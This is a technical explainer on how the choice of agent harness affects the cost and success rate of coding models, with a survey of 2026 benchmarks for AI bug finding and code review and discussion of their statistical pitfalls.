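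The discount applies only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. Switching models or changing the list of tools mid-session forces the provider to process the whole prompt again. If cached input is billed at 10% of the normal price, the next query's input then costs about ten times as much. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put stable text first, add updates at the end, and use a subagent if part of the work needs a cheaper model.

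The bills also include output tokens, which the formula leaves out. The table shows Liu and Han's average cost per trial, in Chinese yuan except for Claude Opus 5.5. Where they ran a model twice and reported the costs separately, it shows the cost of the first run.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
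| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, easier | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |

Each harness was the most expensive on at least one model. OpenCode was by far the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash but the most expensive with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The largest cost gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it grew to 4.0 times in a second run. Over the two runs, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks.

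Default settings can matter as much as the harness's design. Liu and Han also ran Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, which did not turn on extended thinking by default. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, one or two fewer than with the current release, at 44% of the cost. A team that finds one harness much cheaper than another should check that both use the same reasoning settings before switching.

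## How much the harness changes the success rate

The same model can cost several times more in one harness than in another, but it is less clear whether the harness also changes how many tasks the model solves. Some studies that kept the model fixed found gaps in success rate of more than 20 points between harnesses, while others found no difference they could distinguish from chance.

### Evidence for large gaps

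OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent harness that people use for browsing and office work as well as code. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested how well OpenClaw and four similar harnesses fix real bugs, using 350 tasks in eight programming languages from two offshoots of SWE-bench. Every harness had the same task prompt and one-hour limit. With the model Qwen 3.6-flash, the best harness's success rate was 27.4 percentage points higher than the worst's. With GLM 5.1, the gap was 12.5 points. Across nine models running in OpenClaw, the gap between the best and worst model was 29.4 points.

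Those figures come from one run of each harness with each model. A later version of the paper covers seven harnesses and three models, and averages three runs of each pairing. The largest gap between harnesses, again on Qwen 3.6-flash, was 24.3 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rates ranged from 71.5% to 81.7%. The Hermes Agent harness had the highest average with all three models.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 23.8 points between the best and worst of six harnesses, averaged over eight models. Each score is the agent's task completion multiplied by marks for how well it worked, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave after reading the transcript, so the gap is not a difference in resolve rate. On completion alone, first-placed NanoBot was still 21.6 points ahead of last-placed OpenClaw. Only 22 of the 106 tasks are software engineering, and the rest include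 data analysis and office work.

That ranking changed in the benchmark's next version, which has new scoring and covers 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. On its 274 general tasks, OpenClaw beat NanoBot with nine of the ten models, and NanoBot came last with six. For most models, the best and worst harnesses were about 5 to 10 points apart. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness.

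GPT-5's scores on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard range from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex CLI, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). These are separate submissions, so other settings may differ too. Outside coding, *OfficePrism* (2026) compared ten models in five harnesses on business tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4.

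### Evidence for small gaps

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each.

| Model | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 46% | 46% |

The largest gap was 8 points, or four tasks, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which removed one of the usual differences between harnesses and may have narrowed the gaps.

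Harnesses with similar scores can behave differently. Vats and Golev classified 14 of OpenHands-SDK's 100 trials as cases where it accepted a plausible but wrong solution, and found no such cases for the other two harnesses. A developer would have to check OpenHands-SDK's work more carefully.

The study's better-known finding is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But Goose's reported total works out to under 800 tokens a turn, which seems too few for a prompt that includes instructions and a growing history. Some of the 40-fold difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens.

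In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with the two harnesses it normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop, while Triframe has subagents propose and rate several possible actions before each step. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes successfully half the time.

To allow for chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of them. The GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, METR's own harness, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

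METR tested Claude Code and Codex without a user, although both normally have one who checks in. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex still wrote a short report to a user, sometimes offering to commit its changes. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5, although the version tuned for coding might suit Codex better. The token budget mattered less than expected, as raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed Opus 4.5's result in Claude Code.

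*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compares models and harnesses directly and concludes that the model matters about three times as much as the harness. Twelve models run in the OpenClaw harness scored between 4.3% and 21.1%, a range of 16.8 points. GPT-5.5's score varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 points across three.

That ratio is too high, because a larger group tends to cover a wider range. Even if harness scores were as spread out as model scores, the range across 12 models would be nearly twice the range across three harnesses. Adjusting for this raises Opus 4.7's range across harnesses from 7.2 points to about 14, not far below the 16.8 across models, but raises GPT-5.5's only from 4.9 to about 7. Because the scores are low, small differences in points can also be large in relative terms. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in its worst harness and 20.4%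 in its best, an increase of about 55%.

Successive updates to a harness may add little. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without a matching gain in quality. Users often report that an agent has got worse after an update and blame the model, although it was the harness that changed.

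### Reruns as the yardstick

Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one of these harnesses. They compared the gap between harnesses with the change between runs in the same harness to see how much of the gap could be chance.

All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which human annotators expected to take an engineer more than an hour. The table shows how many each agent solved, with reruns after the comma.

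| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Each of the three harnesses has the highest success rate with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie for first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over the seven models, the harnesses' success rates are within 1.5 points of each other. A single run can be misleading. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but each harness solved 24 in the second.

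The median flip rate on these tasks was 13% for both a rerun and a harness swap, and 26% for a model swap. Some of the increase for model swaps is expected, because the weakest model solved about 10 tasks and the strongest solved 38, and two models that far apart must get different results on many tasks.

Even with equal flip rates, each harness could consistently beat the others on certain tasks. Liu and Han checked for this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved a given task in each of the two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in the other seven. Chance would produce about the same split, though 12 cases are too few to reveal a weak pattern.

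The agents also edited mostly the same files whichever harness they used. The similarity between the sets of files edited in two trials, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed.

Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks (391 for Opus 5.5). Each cell gives the first harness's lead in points, with a 90% interval.

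| Model | Claude Code over mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code over OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent over OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

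In eight of the 12 comparisons, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. Liu and Han first set this margin at 10 points and tightened it to 5 after the first runs on these tasks. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is 0.2 points, and its whole interval lies within 2 points of zero, even though one has a preamble 20 times as long as the other's. The evidence for any single model is weaker, since a real difference of 3 or 4 points would fit several of the intervals.

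The clearest exception is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trails the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead leads mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, over two runs and with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This is the largest of 21 gaps on the hard tasks, so chance has probably exaggerated it. On the easier tasks, the same two agents are less than 2 points apart. Testing OpenCode with only one of these models would have been misleading about the other.

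The results were similar outside bug fixing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited spreadsheets about equally well in all three harnesses, and any difference was at most 2 points. On a data-analysis benchmark, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

The study covers only three mature harnesses, so it can't show how badly a poor one would do. It also relies mainly on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that models had memorised some of the fixes. A model that has memorised a fix can probably reproduce it in any harness, which would make the harnesses look more alike. With Opus 5.5, all three harnesses solved 358 of the 391 tasks and none solved 15, so their results differed on only 18.

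### Why the studies disagree

Chance can explain many of the smaller gaps. At a 13% flip rate, two runs of the same agent on 50 tasks would typically differ by about 5 points, so Vats and Golev's 8-point gap could be noise. Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code, which is too small to confirm reliably with one run of even 445 tasks. But chance can't explain the results of Zheng and colleagues. With 350 tasks at the same flip rate, two identical agents would differ by more than 4 points only about one time in 20, but the gap on Qwen 3.6-flash was still 24.3 points after three runs.

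Another possible cause is the adapter, the software that connects a harness to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues first connected OpenClaw with a minimal adapter, which asked the model to write its patch as text at the end. A wrong line number or missing line break could make the patch impossible to apply. With this adapter and GLM 5.1, OpenClaw resolved 19.1% of the tasks. With the full adapter, which let the model edit the files and then used git to extract the changes, it resolved 73.4%.

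They used full adapters when comparing harnesses, so this 54-point difference is not part of the 27.4. But it shows that a benchmark's developers can change a harness's score more than the harness's designers can. Smaller faults also affect scores. OpenCode, running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard tasks, scored 11 points higher after Liu and Han installed a search program that it couldn't download offline. METR had to rescore some runs because its software had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks.

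Cut-off responses probably explain part of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. Thirty-four of its trials ended when a response reached the length limit, and asking the model to continue helped little. When Liu and Han raised the limit from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, the agent solved 99 of 146 trials, up from 86, which is suggestive but not significant. When they excluded every task on which either harness had hit a limit or lost its trial, OpenCode's deficit roughly halved, to 3.4 points behind Claude Code and 4.6 behind mini-SWE-agent. They ruled out a shorter time limit as the cause, since none of OpenCode's trials on these tasks had reached it.

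The harness can matter much more when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one harness, Yuj. The first keeps the whole conversation and stops when the window is full. The second shortens older tool output as the window fills, and prompts the model to try something else when it keeps repeating a failing command. With a 20,480-token window, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the first configuration and 72 in the second. With a 262,144-token window, the gap nearly disappeared. Fan and colleagues also found almost no gap when they tested compaction.

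Three other models that Lewis tested at the small window size also solved more tasks in the second configuration. The increase from 43 to 72 is highly significant when each task counts separately, but not when the analysis groups tasks by repository and corrects for multiple tests. The two configurations also differ in several ways, so the study can't show how much each change contributed. In a separate check on all 500 tasks, GPT-5.5 got the same result in plain Yuj and mini-SWE-agent 87.6% of the time. The 12.4% flip rate is close to Liu and Han's figure for a harness swap.

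Training can make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while their base models varied far less. The big developers' models may be less affected. Opus 5.5 did no better on the hard tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code than in the other two harnesses, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 in DeepSeek's harness, which is in the middle of its range in other harnesses.

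Weaker models also seem to depend more on the harness, as *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) notes in summarising Harness-Bench. The 39-point gap for Qwen3.8-27B is one example. Goose has no tool for reading text files because models are meant to use the shell. In 261 transcripts that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen tried to call a missing tool 69 times, nearly always a file reader. Other models read the files through the shell. These failed calls affected only 33 tasks, so they explain just part of the gap. In some other Goose tasks, Qwen worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote its plan down.

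Most of the large gaps therefore seem to come from a harness doing badly with a particular model, rather than from one doing unusually well. The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fit this explanation. In the later version of Claw-SWE-Bench, the model's scores in its best three harnesses were within 2.1 points of each other, and the other four harnesses widened the range to 10 points. In Liu and Han's study, its scores on the easier tasks were within 2 points of each other across all three harnesses. A team choosing between well-maintained coding harnesses should expect a small difference in success rate, but it should still test whether a harness does badly with its own model.

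Hermes Agent came first with all three models in Claw-SWE-Bench, which suggests that some harnesses may have a modest advantage across models. Liu and Han did not test Hermes Agent.

### Disclosing, fixing or varying the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that readers can learn little about a model from its score on long tasks unless they know which harness was used. They accept comparisons that either run every model in the same harness or vary both models and harnesses and report how much each changes the score.

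They also make the stronger claim that differences between harnesses often matter more than differences between leading models. To test it, they ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The minimal harness doesn't shorten the history or retry failed tool calls. The improved one does both, and the full one also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

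| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching from the minimal harness to the full one raises the success rate by 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same harness differ by at most 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the variance between models.

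The gain from the fuller harnesses looks real, since every model improved at each step. The ratio of 7.8 is much less informative. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and designed the harnesses to differ, so a high ratio was likely. The variance between the models, 2.37, is also close to the 2.2 or so that three equally good models would show by chance in this design, given a rerun flip rate of 13%.

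The paper also reports that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals involve a lead of half a percentage point, or one trial in 200. Other papers, including *When Agents Fail* (2026), also report reversals, but a reversal between closely matched models is weak evidence until a rerun reproduces it.

The top models on a leaderboard are often only a point or two apart, so even a small harness effect could decide their order, and that is reason enough to disclose the harness. Zhang and colleagues propose that every submission include a Harness Card describing the runtime and its limits, tools, context handling, retry rules, logs, checks on the model's output, and permissions. This would take researchers little effort and make results easier to reproduce.

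Running every model in the same harness allows a fair comparison, but only for that harness. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The lower score should be used for comparison with other models' scores in the standard harness, but the higher one is probably more relevant to people who use Claude Code.

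Varying both the model and the harness avoids this problem but costs more. Zhang and colleagues accept a minimum of two models, each tested in the same two harnesses, and Liu and Han would add a rerun. Running all four pairs twice would take eight runs, or 320 trials on a private set of 40 tasks. At $1 to $2 a trial, a small team could afford the $320 to $640 total, though 40 tasks would reveal only a large effect.

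### The case for testing products as shipped

One objection is that separating the model from the harness is artificial, because people use complete agents. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection for someone choosing a product, and limit their demand to scores presented as comparisons between models.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for building financial spreadsheets, defines a harness as everything around the model that a practitioner receives as one product, including the default settings. It doesn't try to work out which part caused a difference. Vats and Golev likewise left each harness with its own budget controls, which they consider part of the system a user gets. Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only the time limit. These unequal limits make the results harder to explain.

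Equalising the settings could mislead developers who are choosing a tool. If OpenCode cuts off Qwen's long responses by default, developers who install that combination will see some tasks fail because of it, and a test with a raised limit will overstate the success rate they would get. But a researcher who wants to know whether OpenCode's tools or prompts are worse should remove the cut-offs before comparing them.

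Commercial products also make full disclosure difficult. Some of those tested in *MBABench-2.0* don't show a version number, so the paper records the date of every attempt and treats the scores as snapshots. A team can do the same, and note the harness version where there is one. If the success rate falls after an update, rerunning the old release with the same model will help show whether the harness caused the drop.

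## Measuring how well agents find bugs

Most tests so far gave the agent a bug report or feature request and graded its patch. Finding unreported bugs is a separate skill, and it is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase.

### Three kinds of bug finding

Developers use "bug finding" for three tasks, and the Django username bug could serve as a test of each.

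In code review, the agent would receive the pull request that first added the faulty check. It would see the diff (the lines the change adds and removes), the description and usually the rest of the repository. It would succeed if one of its comments explained that `$` lets a name end in a line break.

In a repository search, the agent would receive all of Django with no hint about where to look. It would return a list of suspected bugs, each with a location and an explanation, and would succeed if one of them matched the username bug.

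In the third task, the agent has to trace a failure that someone has already noticed to its cause. It might receive a user's complaint, a failing test or a set of logs. *Inquest* (2026) points out that logs show where the software detected a failure, which may be far from the code that caused it. *Inquest* scores an agent on how well it ranks the files that the real fix changed. This score is only approximate, since a fix often tidies up other files too. Snorkel AI also requires the agent to fix the bug. In one of its "Investigate" tasks, the backlog in a database's replication system grows for hours until someone restarts the system, and the agent has to find and fix the cause.

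Scores on these bug-finding tasks are not comparable. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 received a failing test and the code that the test ran. In the best setting, its top five guesses included at least one faulty location for 88.4% of the bugs, and every faulty location for 72.1%. Newer models that searched whole repositories without a failing test found at most about a fifth of the known bugs.

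### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of the known bugs that an agent finds. Precision is the share of its comments that are correct. Suppose a team runs two agents on code with 40 known bugs, and each correct comment identifies a different bug.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 50 | 20 |
| Right | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong | 26 | 4 |
| Precision | 24/50 = 48% | 16/20 = 80% |
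| Recall | 24/40 = 60% | 16/40 = 40% |

F1 combines the two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 2 × 0.48 × 0.60 / 1.08 for A and 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / 1.20 for B. Both come to about 0.53, although the agents would be very different to work with. A finds eight more bugs, but its reviewer has to dismiss 22 more wrong comments. At ten minutes per comment, that takes 220 minutes, or about 28 minutes for each extra bug. That time would be well spent on software that handles payments, but probably wasted on a prototype.

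A low F1 can therefore come from too many wrong comments or too few comments. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-round reviews, the best model scored slightly above 0.55. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 scored lower mainly because their cautious reviews missed many defects.

### Where the answer key comes from

Many benchmarks use bugs that developers later fixed. Researchers start from the fix and use git to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. This tracing can go wrong, for example when the last person to touch a line only reformatted it. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) used Claude Code for the tracing and found that some of Claude Code's disagreements with the answer key were due to errors in the key. In one case, the key listed a change that affected only iOS as the cause of an Android bug.

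Another method is to plant bugs. *WitnessGym* (2026) has a model insert a small, realistic bug into working code, and the bug counts only if it makes a given command fail. The researchers then know what is wrong and where, but planted bugs may not resemble the mistakes developers make.

Expert reviewers can also supply the answer key, through their comments on old pull requests or a checklist like the one Fullscript uses for its review tasks. Reviewers notice design problems that no test would catch, but they miss bugs and argue about style.

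None of these methods produces a complete list of bugs. A grader counts any finding that doesn't match the key as a false alarm, even if the bug is real. In the example above, suppose that 13 of A's 26 "wrong" comments describe real bugs missing from the key, and that B found none of them. Adding those bugs to the key brings the total to 53, raises A's F1 to 0.72 and lowers B's to 0.44, so A and B tied only because the key was incomplete.

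*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. It took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories as of 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents then searched the old versions in a purpose-built harness that runs a separate session for each small group of files. In single runs of this harness, the best recall was 20.8% and the best precision was 8.1%. But when a panel of models checked a sample of the findings that matched none of the collected bugs, it confirmed 84% of them as real bugs. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings on which both reached a verdict.

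That doesn't make all these findings useful. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but only 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a kind of input the code was supposed to support made up 18% of fixes but only 8% of findings. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents found unfixed for at least ten years. Some of those bugs are probably trivial, while others may matter but have never been noticed.

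Benchmarks can reduce the problem by including code without the bug. For each programming language, *Sphinx* (2026) includes 50 bug-free changes among 500 to also test whether a model leaves correct code alone. Benchmarks can also grade usefulness separately. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 SWE-bench Verified bugs to the pull requests that introduced them. It measured how often each agent found the known bug, and used models to judge whether the agent's other comments were useful.

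Agents that write more useful comments don't necessarily find more bugs. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, wrote useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini each found about a third of the bugs when they could revise their reviews, but GPT-5-mini's usefulness rate was 17 percentage points lower. The three judges agreed on which agents did better but gave them different scores, so Pereira and colleagues advise comparing agents only under the same judge.

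### Reviewing real pull requests

CRBugBench, introduced in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), is the most detailed of these 2026 benchmarks on ordinary bugs. The team, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, built 1,000 review tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 more from two large private ones. In about half of the public tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the rest someone reported it afterwards. When the researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand, 37 were real and possible to find from the material available.

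The agent isn't told that the change contains a bug. It ranks its findings by severity, and three models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. The table averages the two groups of public tasks. All the models ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness.

| Model | Bug in first finding | Bug in first five | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 71.9% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
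| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.8% | 58.3% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 47.7% | 2.3 | $1.22 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, recall within the first five findings rose by 24 points, but recall from the first finding rose by only 6, so most of the gain came from bugs further down the list. Opus 5 also wrote nearly three times as many findings. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so the table doesn't show how many of the extra findings were worth reading. A team that reads only the top comment would gain little by choosing Opus 5 over Luna, which costs about a fifth as much.

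Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. Yang, He and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of all these bugs, assuming people still caught every bug they had caught without the agent. That figure may be too high, because their paper cites an experiment in which AI reviews drew reviewers' attention towards minor issues and did not help them find more serious ones.

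Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on the private repositories. About a fifth of the drop is explained by the fact that only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. Models may also have seen some of the public fixes in training. Agents did worse on large changes and on pull requests that were themselves bug fixes.

Agents that missed a bug had usually opened the right file. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. In one task from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described its intended behavior. Running the code might have exposed the fault, but agents ran code in only 8% of their steps.

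Companies that sell review tools publish benchmarks too. Qodo reports that its reviewer beat Anthropic's by 12 F1 points on a test Qodo built from planted bugs. Tenki's *Code Review Benchmarks* (2026) calls its test independent and ranks Tenki first, with 84 of 122 bugs caught. These results could be accurate, but each company chose the bugs and scoring rules for the test its own product won.

### Claude Code against Codex

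*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, March 2026) compared the two directly. The team, mostly from the National University of Singapore, turned 234 human review comments on 184 pull requests into tests. Each tool reviewed the pull requests, and a separate coding agent then revised the code using the tool's comments. The tool got credit for raising an issue if the revised code passed the test for that issue.

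| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,336 | 324 |
| Comments per pull request | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| All 234 tests passed | 32.1% | 20.1% |
| 42 tests that run the code | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 192 tests that inspect the source | 30.7% | 16.1% |

Claude Code's lead comes entirely from the tests that inspect the source. These tests can require a particular fix. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it, so it failed the test. On the tests that run the code, which are closest to bug finding, each tool passed 16 of 42, though Codex made about a quarter as many comments overall as Claude Code.

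The result is weak evidence about precision, because the benchmark doesn't count wrong comments. In a hand check of 92 comments from four tools, 84% were useful, but the sample covered only six pull requests. The agent that revised the code was also Claude Code, which may have followed comments in its own style more easily.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on 265 real changes that introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of these changes, the University of Illinois team ran an attack on the code before the change, after it and after the repair, and checked that only the version with the vulnerability failed. An agent gets credit only if it explains the cause of the flaw.

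| Agent | Flaws found | Recall | Cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI | 202 | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 196 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 157 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI | 148 | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |

The top two agents are statistically tied. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in the same harness is about 20 points, nine times the gap between the leading Claude and GPT agents. Grok 4.6, running in Claude Code, had the highest recall, at 78.1%. Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but using Sonnet 4.6 as the judge would have changed only seven of the verdicts on Opus 5.5's reviews.

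Here too, in most of the misses (68%), the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program had already released. All eight agents commented on the file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT agents described a logic error. A benchmark that checked only the location would have counted these wrong explanations as successes, along with about three-quarters of the reviews of the repaired code, which no longer contained the flaw.

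*PROBE* compares models on whole-repository bug search, running each in its maker's harness at medium effort. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI found 16.9% of the known bugs with 6.7% precision, and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code found 7.9% with 5.8% precision. Sonnet is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so this result is weak evidence about how the harnesses compare.

*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that, on questions in Scale AI's benchmark about why a system seems to misbehave, GPT models tended to run experiments but leave parts of the question unanswered, while Claude models tended to reason from the source without running anything. In CRBugBench, however, Opus 5 ran code more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (9.7% of steps against 6.9%), so this difference may depend on the task or the model version.

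### How instructions and the harness shift the balance

Telling a model to report only serious problems can lower recall without changing how many bugs it notices. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that this model follows such instructions more closely than earlier models did. It may investigate just as thoroughly but leave out bugs it judges not serious enough. A team that upgraded its model and kept the old prompt could see recall fall and wrongly conclude that the new model was worse at finding bugs.

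Anthropic recommends asking for every issue, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, and filtering the list in a separate step. If one pass has to both find and filter issues, the prompt should define the threshold concretely. "Report any bugs that could cause incorrect behavior" is clearer than a request for "important" issues.

CRBugBench offers an independent test of this advice. Copilot CLI's default review prompt encourages the model to report only important findings. When Yang, He and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list instead, Opus 4.8 went from 2.8 findings per review to 4.7, and its recall within the first five findings rose by about 6 points at roughly 10% higher cost. Opus 5 went from 6.3 findings to 10.0 with no gain in recall within the first five, probably because it was already reporting most of what it found.

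Commercial products build such choices into the harness. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes several agents that look for bugs in parallel, check them to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's documentation, the product looks by default for bugs that would break production. Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These figures don't show whether the tool finds most bugs or whether most of its comments are right.

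The same model can write few review comments in one product and many in another. CodeRabbit, which sells a review tool, found that GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known issues but that only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Opus 5 wrote fewer comments, and a larger share of them were right. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 wrote twice as many findings as Sol and caught more bugs. The two tests used different prompts and tasks, which is a reason to be wary of broad claims that some models are naturally good at finding bugs and others at planning.

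Specialised security harnesses can raise or lower recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points compared with ordinary Codex CLI, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost about ten times the typical amount and produced more findings to read.

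The results of a repository search depend heavily on how the harness divides the work. Paina and colleagues first gave GPT-5.6 Luna a simple prompt and one session per repository. It reported 65 bugs across all 20 repositories, with 32.3% precision and 0.9% recall. They then ran Luna in the harness they built for the benchmark, which divides the files into 740 groups and adds background notes on each project. Luna reported 2,774 bugs, and recall rose to 7.6% while precision fell to 7.0%.

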